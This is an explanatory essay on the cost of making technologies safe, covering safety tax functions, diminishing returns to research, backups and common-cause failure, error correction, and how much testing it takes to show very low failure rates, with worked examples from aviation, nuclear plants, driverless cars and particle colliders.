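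The money for safety may also have to be spent before the discovery is made. Bostrom expects that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, but that there might be only a few hours or days of warning before it was needed. He mentions the option of building the system in advance but leaving most of its powers unused.

A common criticism is that the balls in the urn don't have fixed colours, because a beneficial discovery can make later ones less dangerous. Better vaccines and faster detection of outbreaks, for example, reduce the harm an engineered virus could do, so slowing down research in general might leave people less prepared for a dangerous discovery. The reply is that a safeguard still has to be put in place after it is discovered. A virus may need to be released only once, while protection has to reach billions of people and keep working.

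The criticism is strong for engineered diseases, where ordinary medical progress helps, but weak for the easy nuclear bomb, where nobody knows of a defence to develop first. Bostrom changes the urn when he discusses the order of discoveries. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or elastic bands between them, so that pulling one out drags others along. With those changes, researchers have some idea of what they are about to draw.

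Critics also dispute the remedy. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that black balls exist but disputes that worldwide surveillance would be a helpful response. When a commenter objected that this wasn't a disagreement with Bostrom, the author quoted Bostrom's statement that a general defence against black balls "would need" such surveillance. Bostrom does write this, but he also says his paper makes no overall judgment on whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers.

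### Discoveries that help both attack and defence

Many discoveries increase both capability and safety. Stronger steel makes a boiler less likely to burst at a given pressure, but it also lets engineers raise the pressure. AI that automates research could likewise speed up both capability and safety work. The cost of keeping a technology safe rises or falls depending on which effect is larger, and this can change as the technology develops.

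Garfinkel and Dafoe show how this can happen in war. In their model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at any of several points along a border, and only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each. Suppose there are ten points with room for 10,000 attackers each, and each defender puts two attackers out of action. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they do best by spreading out evenly. The attackers do best by sending 10,000 troops to as many points as they can. The table shows what happens when both armies grow at the same rate.

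| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

With 10,000 troops on each side, the attackers meet only 1,000 defenders at the point they choose. They lose 2,000 troops and the other 8,000 get through. If both armies grow, the attackers benefit at first because they can break through in more places. But each point has room for only 10,000 attackers, while the number of defenders there keeps rising, and 5,000 defenders are enough to stop them all. An invention that lets both sides double their armies therefore helps the attackers if each side starts with 10,000 troops and the defenders if each starts with 25,000 or more.

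Stopping every attack takes 50,000 defenders, whether the attackers have 10,000 troops or a million. That is 500 percent of the smaller army but 5 percent of the larger one. Once the border has that many defenders, it won't need more unless it gets longer.

Garfinkel and Dafoe mention France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. They think France's defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources. They read the Normandy landings of 1944 similarly. The Allies used disinformation to spread Germany's troops over many possible landing sites, and much larger armies on both sides would have let Germany defend each site more comfortably.

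They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A full defence at any one point must stop an attack there, and the defenders must be able to afford a full defence everywhere. Until the defenders reach that level, the attackers must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed only if it succeeds at one or more points.

Missile attacks on a warship probably fail the second condition. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Suppose that each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it targets, and that every missile that gets past them hits the ship. With k interceptors for each of A missiles, the expected number of hits is:

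A × 0.2^k

To keep this number at one or below, the ship needs more interceptors per missile as the attack grows: two against 10 missiles, three against 100 and five against 1,000. If a discovery made missiles and interceptors equally cheap, so that both sides bought more in the same proportion, the ship would be in greater danger, although the same change could make the border safer.

### The cost of an unknown solution

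Researchers usually don't know how much a safeguard will cost to discover. Cotton-Barratt worked on this problem about ten years before he wrote *Safety tax functions*. In his simplest model, a problem stays completely unsolved until total spending reaches its difficulty, D, and is then completely solved. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest power of ten.

Suppose that D lies somewhere between x and y, and that every tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain it. On a logarithmic scale, the probability then forms a flat box from log x to log y. Spending z covers the part of the box from log x to log z, so the chance that z is enough equals that part's share of the width:

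P = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If a solution will cost between 1 million and 10 billion dollars, and each tenfold range is equally likely, then spending 10 million gives a 25 percent chance of finding it, 100 million gives 50 percent and 1 billion gives 75 percent. Each additional 25 points costs about ten times as much as the last. If researchers have spent 100 million without success, they know the solution costs more than that, and the chance that another 100 million will be enough is log 2 / log 100, or about 15 percent.

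The flat box represents ignorance about a problem, so it can be wrong when something is known about that problem. If part of the work is predictable and costs 1 billion dollars, there is no chance of succeeding for less. If people already know a slow method that would cost 1 billion, they need not spend more than that looking for a faster one. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* adds that some problems may have no solution, such as teleportation, which the laws of physics might forbid. The same essay notes that for routine work, such as hauling away rubbish, results are roughly proportional to the money spent. Many running costs of safety, such as inspections, are for this kind of work.

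Cotton-Barratt argues that progress across a field of many problems also tends to grow with the logarithm of spending. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. Solving the first group costs $10 million in total, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. If harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, each group adds the same progress but costs ten times as much as the one before.

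The derivation assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, that a problem's value doesn't depend on its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The order in which researchers tackle the problems makes little difference. Cotton-Barratt gets roughly logarithmic returns whether they start with the problems that are the best value for money, start with the easiest, or work on all of them at once, though returns fall off a little more slowly in the last case. He expects the rule to fail at the very beginning and end of a field.

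If returns to research are logarithmic, exponentially growing spending produces steady progress. Cotton-Barratt finds this pattern in the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on first-rate scientific discoveries and in the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which rose roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. This is fairly weak evidence for logarithmic returns. He acknowledges that drug approvals may have slowed relative to spending for other reasons, and he cites a study of leading contributors to scientific fields that found a logarithmic pattern only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, which is considerably faster than logarithmic growth.

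For safety, the assumption most likely to fail is that no discovery matters far more than the rest. A discovery that solves a safety problem permanently would break this assumption, so the model of a single problem with an unknown threshold suits that case better. The logarithmic rule is more plausible for ongoing problems that need many separate fixes.

The rule could also explain a rising tax. Suppose that capability and safety research both follow the rule, and that one step is the progress from a tenfold increase in spending. If each step in capability requires b steps in safety, the required S grows in proportion to C^b, as it did for the third invented technology in the previous section. The tax therefore rises if b is greater than 1 and falls if b is less than 1.

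### Early and late work

The order of discoveries matters, but Ord argues that the best time to do safety research depends on the kind of work. People can't see distant problems clearly, so early research may address the wrong danger, or one that others would have dealt with anyway. He thinks research on a specific problem, if done too soon, could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

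Other work is more valuable if people do it early. The sooner someone finds out that a field is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save. Early training is useful for longer, and an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could lead to a hundred hours of work later. Ord adds that some specific research has to come early anyway, because without it nobody can tell whether a danger is real or attract serious researchers to work on it.

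He wrote in 2014, when the median expert in a survey he cites gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He recommended that people trying to reduce existential risk spend more of the next decade on general preparation and turn to research on specific risks in the decades after that. The first decade is over, so by his schedule it is now time for more specific research.

Ord later added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early even when the danger is probably far away. If the danger comes early, people will have done little research by then, so each extra piece will matter more. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the danger arrives after 10 units of research and a 95 percent chance that it arrives after 1,000. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit today is worth 100 times as much in the early case. Although the early case is much less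 likely, it contributes about five times as much to that unit's expected value as the late case.

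## What does each further reduction in risk cost?

Suppose a technology's capability stays the same, but the people responsible for it want a lower risk of disaster. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent might take a few extra safeguards, or a hundred times what they have already spent on safety. The cost depends on how fast the risk falls as spending rises and on how well people understand the danger.

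### Two cost schedules

If risk falls exponentially with spending, each additional dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. With S for the safety investment and R for the probability of disaster:

R = R₀ × e^(−kS)

Here R₀ is the risk with no safety spending, and k measures how effective the spending is. Solving for the spending S gives S = ln(R₀/R) / k, a logarithmic form that also appears in models of AI pacing. Making R ten times smaller requires an additional ln 10 / k, or about 2.3/k, in spending. This amount is the same whether the risk starts at 10 percent or at one in a million.

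Risk could instead follow a power law, falling in proportion to S^(−b), where S is the total investment in safety and b is positive. A tenfold cut in risk then requires (S₂/S₁)^(−b) = 1/10, so total investment has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/b). That factor is 10 if b is 1 and 100 if b is 0.5.

The table applies these schedules to a technology with a capability of 1,000 million dollars. Under each schedule, a safety investment of 10 million reduces the risk to 10 percent. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with the safety tax in brackets.

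| Risk limit | Exponential | Power law, b = 1 | Power law, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| 1% | 20 (2%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 (100%) |
| 0.1% | 30 (3%) | 1,000 (100%) | 100,000 (10,000%) |
| 0.01% | 40 (4%) | 10,000 (1,000%) | 10,000,000 (1,000,000%) |

These cases look the same at the 10 percent limit, but at 0.01 percent, one costs 40 million dollars and another costs 10 trillion.

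Even on the exponential schedule, each percentage point of risk costs more to remove than the last. Ten million dollars cuts the risk from 10 to 1 percent, a drop of nine points, but the next 10 million cuts it only to 0.1 percent, a drop of less than one point. Eventually a further cut costs more than the losses it is expected to prevent. Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 billion dollars, and that people want to minimise the sum of safety spending and expected losses. On the exponential schedule, they should spend about 44 million dollars and accept a risk of about 1 in 23,000. On the power law with b = 0.5, they should spend about 630 million, or 14 times as much, and accept a risk of 1.3 percent, which is nearly 300 times as high.

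### Backups and shared causes

Backups are the simplest way to make risk fall exponentially with spending. If a pump fails on 1 percent of the occasions when a plant needs it, and a second pump fails independently of the first, both fail together once in 10,000 occasions. With a third independent pump, all three fail together once in a million. Each added pump costs about the same and divides the risk by 100.

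Real backups often fail for the same reason. Two pumps may draw on one power supply, or the same technician may have fitted the same wrong part to both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes it as components failing together through a shared cause and something that couples them. Engineers usually estimate it with the beta-factor model. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, this model became the de facto standard because IEC 61508, a safety standard, considers it.

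The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures has a shared cause that disables every copy, and that the rest are independent. If each copy fails with probability q, the chance that all n copies fail is approximately:

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Suppose each of two copies has a 1 percent chance of failing (q), and 5 percent of those failures come from causes that disable both copies (β). Shared causes then make both copies fail in 5 cases out of 10,000, and independent failures add about 0.9.

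| Copies | Joint failures per 10,000, all independent | Joint failures per 10,000, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5.00 |

The second copy is still worth buying, but the third lowers the failure rate only a little and the fourth hardly at all. No number of copies brings the rate below 5 in 10,000. Halving the shared fraction from 5 to 2.5 percent would lower the two-copy rate to about 3.5 in 10,000. Further reductions therefore have to come from sharing less between copies, through separate power supplies, different designs or different maintenance crews, and the cost of these may not rise in the same way as the cost of adding copies.

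An estimate of risk that treats failures as independent can be far too low if even a small fraction of them are shared. Ten independent copies that each fail 1 percent of the time would all fail together once in 10^20 occasions. If 1 percent of each copy's failures are shared by all ten, they would all fail together about once in 10,000 occasions.

Software is especially prone to this problem. Shorthill and colleagues adapt the model to the digital systems that monitor and control industrial plants. Two computers running the same program on the same input will hit the same bug, so for that kind of failure β is close to 1 and the second computer provides no protection.

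The beta-factor model is crude. A shared cause might disable only two of four copies, in which case the floor in the table is too high. The shared fraction is also hard to measure, because engineers have to estimate it from joint failures, which they rarely see.

### Why very low error can be cheap

Error-correcting codes, one of Cotton-Barratt's examples of a once-and-done problem, use redundancy more efficiently than backups do. An obvious way to protect a message is to send every digit several times and let the receiver take a majority vote. More repetitions make errors rarer but take longer to send, so a stricter limit on errors means a slower message.

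Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) includes an example of a better method, which he credits to Richard Hamming. Noise damages at most one digit in every block of seven. Four of the digits carry the message, and the sender chooses the other three so that each of these groups has an even sum:

- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7

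If the sixth digit flips, the sums of the top two groups become odd and the sum of the last group stays even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary, so the receiver knows which digit to correct. Three check digits for every four message digits are enough to remove every error.

Shannon also proved that every noisy line has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. If the sender stays at or below that rate, some code makes errors as rare as anyone likes. Over long enough messages, the achievable rate is the same whether the sender tolerates an error rate of 10 percent or one in a billion, so a stricter limit on errors need not take up a growing share of the line.

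The sender accepts a longer delay instead. In Shannon's proof, the chance of confusing the right message with another one shrinks roughly as 2^(−Tη), where T is the length of the transmission in seconds and η is the gap between the line's capacity and the rate in use. If the capacity is 1,000 bits per second and the sender uses 900, each tenfold cut in this chance lengthens the transmission by about a thirtieth of a second. Errors from unusually bad stretches of noise also become rarer as transmissions get longer.

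The theorem has conditions that many safety problems don't meet. Above the line's capacity, no code can remove all the uncertainty about what the sender meant. The redundancy also has to suit the noise. If each digit in Hamming's code had an independent 1 percent chance of flipping, two or more would flip in about 0.2 percent of blocks, and the receiver would misread those blocks. That is still much better than sending four unprotected digits, at least one of which would flip 3.9 percent of the time. But a code can correct fewer errors when an attacker chooses which digits to damage than when the errors are random, because the attacker will pick the worst combination.

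It is also possible to prove that a solution exists without finding one. Shannon averaged the error over all the codes in a large random collection and showed that the average was tiny, so at least one code had to have an error that small. He acknowledged that building a code this way was generally impractical.

### Backups for quantum computers

Quantum computers have shown both the exponential fall and the floor. Their basic units, qubits, make errors far too often for most useful calculations, so engineers use codes that spread the information in one protected qubit over many physical ones. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) tested codes of three sizes. Size is measured by a number called distance, and a code of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Each time the distance rose by two, the error rate fell by a factor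 of 2.14, reaching 0.143 percent per cycle of error correction at a distance of seven.

If that factor held for larger codes, raising the distance by six would cut errors about tenfold. Starting from a distance of seven, three such cuts would add 240, 384 and 528 qubits. If errors fell exponentially with the number of qubits, each cut would add the same number. The additions grow because the number of qubits rises with the square of the distance, but they grow by far less than tenfold each time.

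This works only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a threshold. Above it, a larger code performs worse than a smaller one because the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct. The Google team confirmed this by deliberately adding errors until the larger codes lost their advantage.

To see whether the error rate would stop falling at some point, the team used a simpler code that protects against only one type of error at a time and can reach much lower error rates. The error rate fell 8.4-fold each time the code's distance increased by two, but the improvement slowed beyond a distance of about 15, and the rate levelled off near one in 10 billion per cycle. Over five and a half hours, the processor had six large bursts of errors, each affecting roughly 30 neighbouring qubits. The team didn't know what caused them.

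An earlier experiment hit a floor about 10,000 times higher. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) traces that floor to a high-energy event and names cosmic rays as one source of such errors. The team attributes the later improvement to a redesign of the junctions in the qubits' circuits, not to larger codes. The engineers had to find and remove one shared cause of errors, and then they found another.

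Shared errors also do harm out of proportion to their number. Qubits sometimes enter a state outside the two they are supposed to use, and this can disturb their neighbours. When the team cleared these states after every cycle, the number of detected errors fell by only 12 percent, but the factor by which a larger code reduced errors rose by 35 percent.

### How far apart the risk contours lie

On Cotton-Barratt's graph, the gap between the risk contours for two limits shows how much higher the safety tax is under the stricter limit. The tax is on a logarithmic scale, so equal gaps mean that it rises by the same factor.

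*Safety tax functions* predicts that the contours will lie fairly close together when people understand a problem well and get extra safety mostly by adding redundancy against accidents. It predicts that they will lie far apart when people have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI. The pumps may be an exception to the first prediction. If copies are the only safeguard available, the contours lie close together down to 5 failures in 10,000, but there is no contour for anything stricter.

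The contours spread farther apart when a problem's difficulty is unknown, because a cautious developer has to prepare for the possibility that the problem is much harder than it looks. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, the problem remains completely unsolved until safety investment reaches an unknown difficulty D. If an unsolved problem always leads to disaster, a developer who is 99 percent sure of having spent enough is accepting a 1 percent risk.

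Suppose also that D has a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of D follows a bell curve. Let M be the median difficulty and σ the spread, the standard deviation of ln D. The investment needed is:

S = M × e^(zσ)

The value of z is 0 for 50 percent confidence, 1.28 for 90 percent, 2.33 for 99 percent and 3.09 for 99.9 percent. D has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.35 of the median if the spread is 0.3, and within a factor of 7.4 if the spread is 2. The table uses a median of 10 million dollars and a capability of 1,000 million.

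| Confidence | Investment at a spread of 0.3 | Investment at a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| 90% | 15 (1.5%) | 130 (13%) |
| 99% | 20 (2%) | 1,049 (105%) |
| 99.9% | 25 (2.5%) | 4,832 (483%) |

Raising confidence from 50 to 99 percent brings the total cost to about twice the median at the small spread and about 105 times the median at the large one. At the small spread, each tenfold cut in risk adds roughly 5 million dollars, much like the exponential schedule. At the large spread, successive tenfold cuts multiply the total by about 8 and then by 4.6, so the cost grows more like a power law, but with a multiplier that gradually shrinks.

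Overconfidence about the spread can leave a developer with far more risk than expected. A developer who believes the spread is 0.3 will spend 20 million dollars and expect a 1 percent risk. If a fair assessment of the evidence would have given a spread of 2, the risk is 36 percent, even with the same best guess about the difficulty.

The strictest limits depend on the far end of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) considers someone who doesn't know even the scale of a problem. After z units of work without success, the chance that one more unit will solve it is α/z for a constant α. The chance that the problem remains unsolved after S units of work then falls as S^(−α), which is the power-law schedule again. Cotton-Barratt sees no obvious way to work out α from first principles, though the history of solved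 problems might give an estimate.

Under his flat box, in which every tenfold range of cost is equally likely, further reductions in risk cost much less. For a range of 1 million to 10 billion dollars, 90 percent confidence costs about 4 billion and 99 percent about 9.1 billion. The last steps look cheap only because the box excludes any cost above 10 billion. He thinks the box is a reasonable approximation in the middle of the range, but the cost of meeting a strict risk limit depends on its upper edge.

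All these distributions also leave out the chance that the problem can't be solved. If that chance is 5 percent, no amount of safety investment can bring the risk below 5 percent, and the only way to meet a stricter limit is to stay below the dangerous level of capability.

### When learning narrows the contours

The contours may move closer together as work goes on. Cotton-Barratt says this depends on the kind of uncertainty and on whether people can tell, at least after paying for the work, that they have dealt with the problem.

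Being able to tell when a safeguard works can save a lot of money. In the lognormal example with a spread of 2, a developer who can't tell has to spend the full 1,049 million dollars to be 99 percent sure the problem is solved. A developer who can tell must be willing to spend that much but stops as soon as the solution works, which means spending 10 million or less half the time and about 57 million on average. For many dangers, though, finding out whether a safeguard works may take a lot of testing.

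A developer learns less from failing to find a solution than from finding one. If the developer has spent 10 million dollars without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, the median estimate of D rises to 39 million dollars and 99 percent confidence requires 1,727 million. The ratio of the second figure to the first falls from 105 to 45, so the contours are closer together, but both are higher.

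Failure is even harder to interpret when researchers don't know whether they are using the right approach. The economist Nicholas Wu models this in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). A researcher can keep working on an existing approach or spend resources to come up with a new one. Some approaches will never work, and even a good one takes longer if the problem is hard. A lack of success could therefore mean that the approach is bad, the problem is hard, or both.

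Suppose an approach has a 50 percent chance of being good and the problem has a 50 percent chance of being hard. A good approach succeeds at a rate of 1 a year on an easy problem and 0.1 a year on a hard one. If the researcher knew that the approach was good, two years without success would raise the probability of a hard problem from 50 to 86 percent. Without that knowledge, the probability rises only to 62 percent, because the lack of success could also mean that the approach is bad. The researcher learns much less about the difficulty from the same two years, so the contours stay wider.

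Wu finds that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A researcher who knew how hard the problem was would have no reason to go back. In the example, the chance that the original approach is good drops from 50 to 32 percent after two years without success. If another approach then also fails for two years, that chance rises to 36 percent, because the second failure is further evidence that the problem is hard and that the original approach needed more time.

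## What does it cost to show that a technology is safe?

A developer who can tell when a safeguard works knows when to stop spending on it, but finding out whether it works also costs money. A technology can be safe without anyone having good reason to believe it is. In that case, people who insist on a strict risk limit have no grounds for using it.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers could confirm such reliability only by collecting statistics from many copies in daily use. Littlewood and Strigini ask how much anyone can know before a system is in use, when people have to decide whether to use it.

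### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour, and testers run it for n hours without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn). For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers choose n so that a system with a rate of exactly p would get through only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

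| Failure rate to rule out | Test hours for 95% confidence | Test hours for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 (4 months) | 4,600 (6 months) |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million (342 years) | 4.6 million (525 years) |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion (525,000 years) |

The last row matches a requirement often quoted for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

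Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more testing, but showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as much. The cost of testing therefore follows the power law of the previous section with b = 1. This holds even when the cost of the safeguard itself grows much more slowly, as it does for error-correcting codes, so at strict limits testing a safeguard can cost far more than the safeguard itself.

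The test also rejects many good systems. A system whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance of running for 3/p hours without a failure, compared with 5 percent for one that only just meets the limit. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing have to build something much safer than the limit, or run a longer test that allows some failures. With one failure allowed, reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 4.7/p hours.

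### Attempts to shorten the test

If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Butler and Finelli examined several ways around this problem for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The obvious one is to test many copies at once, but ten copies, about as many as testers can usually afford, would still take an average of 114,000 years to produce a failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

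Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight after 23 repairs, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

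Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining bugs are hard to find, and removing them makes little difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

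A third idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testers would then need to show only that each version is modestly reliable, and could calculate the reliability of the three together. But Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

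This is the shared-cause problem of the backup pumps, but here testers also can't measure the shared part. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. If testers concluded that the versions fail independently, they would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

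### What design evidence can add

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They also know how a system works, who built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to work out how much this knowledge can add, starting with an observer who has none of it. After t₀ hours without a failure, that observer should put the chance of getting through another t hours at:

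t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failing for 1,000 hours has a 50 percent chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and about a 1 percent chance of failing within the next 10.

Prior knowledge acts like extra hours of successful testing. In the simplest version of the model, an observer who already gives the system an even chance of running for b hours without failure replaces t₀, the hours of successful testing, with b + t₀ in the formula. To conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours, the observer must have already given it an even chance of running for 999,000. Almost all the confidence comes from the earlier belief, so that belief needs very good support.

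A developer's track record is only modest evidence that its next system will be safe. If a company has used the same method on n systems and all of them met their targets, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent, and reaching 99.9 percent takes 998 successes. The formula also assumes that the new system is much like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini write that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

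Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of error, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. The proof may contain a mistake, or the description may leave out something that matters. Keeping a design simple, or close to one already trusted, makes both problems less likely but limits what the system can do. Combining good evidence from several sources justifies more confidence than any single source does, but Littlewood and Strigini judge that the gain isn't dramatic.

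One suggestion is to design systems so that no single complex program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed a lower risk, separate safety mechanisms had to provide the further reduction. Aviation regulators instead asked for good development practice and thorough documentation. They set no numerical target for software errors because they had no trustworthy way to check whether it had been met. Their rules are costly to follow, but following them doesn't establish a failure rate.

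Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, note that fast, cheap computers can now simulate very long tests. The main doubts are now whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also reject the fixed limits that others had read into their earlier paper, because a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are much easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

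Littlewood and Strigini put more weight on a different kind of claim, that a program contains no dangerous faults. Suppose careful design and proof justify 99 percent confidence in this. The chance that the program ever fails dangerously is then at most 1 percent, however long it runs. Testers who relied on bounding the failure rate would have to show a rate below one dangerous failure per 10 billion hours to reach the same 1 percent over 100 million hours of service. That would take 30 billion hours of testing without such a failure. A claim of perfection is realistic only for simple programs, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

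### Miles without a driver

Self-driving cars are too complex for their developers to claim perfection, so the developers have relied heavily on road tests. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculated how many miles such tests would need. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe. The other rows of the table allow for accidents during the test.

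| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

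Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the 3/p rule, this showed only that the fleet's death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

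Those times shrink as the fleet grows. At the same speed, 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks and 11 billion in about five years. But a fleet of that size is a commercial service rather than a test, so the public would already be sharing the road with cars that had not yet been shown to be safe.

A company with a large driverless fleet can establish whether its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do long before it can establish whether they kill fewer. Suppose its cars have driven 200 million miles with one death and 77 reported injuries. Human drivers would have caused about 154 reported injuries over that distance, and the difference is far too large to be luck. But one death in that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. Anyone who concludes from the injuries that the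 cars also kill fewer people is assuming that whatever prevents ordinary injuries prevents fatal crashes equally well.

The comparison must also be fair. Cars that drive only in good weather or on familiar streets should have fewer accidents than the national average, whoever is driving. The human record also changes. It improved from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Each time a company substantially changes the software, it has to argue that the miles driven by the old version still count as evidence.

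### When the argument is wrong

For some disasters there are no failures to count, because the first would be the last. Estimates of such risks come from theory, and the theory may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

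P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the experts' figure. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Only a more trustworthy argument, or a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong, would lower it much.

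The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the arithmetic, as when a mix-up between metric and imperial units destroyed a Mars probe in 1999. It can be in the model, as in the Castle Bravo test. It can also be in the underlying theory, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay helps keep it warm.

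Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, physicists put this risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent.

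The argument had a flaw that experts had overlooked. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they estimated an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

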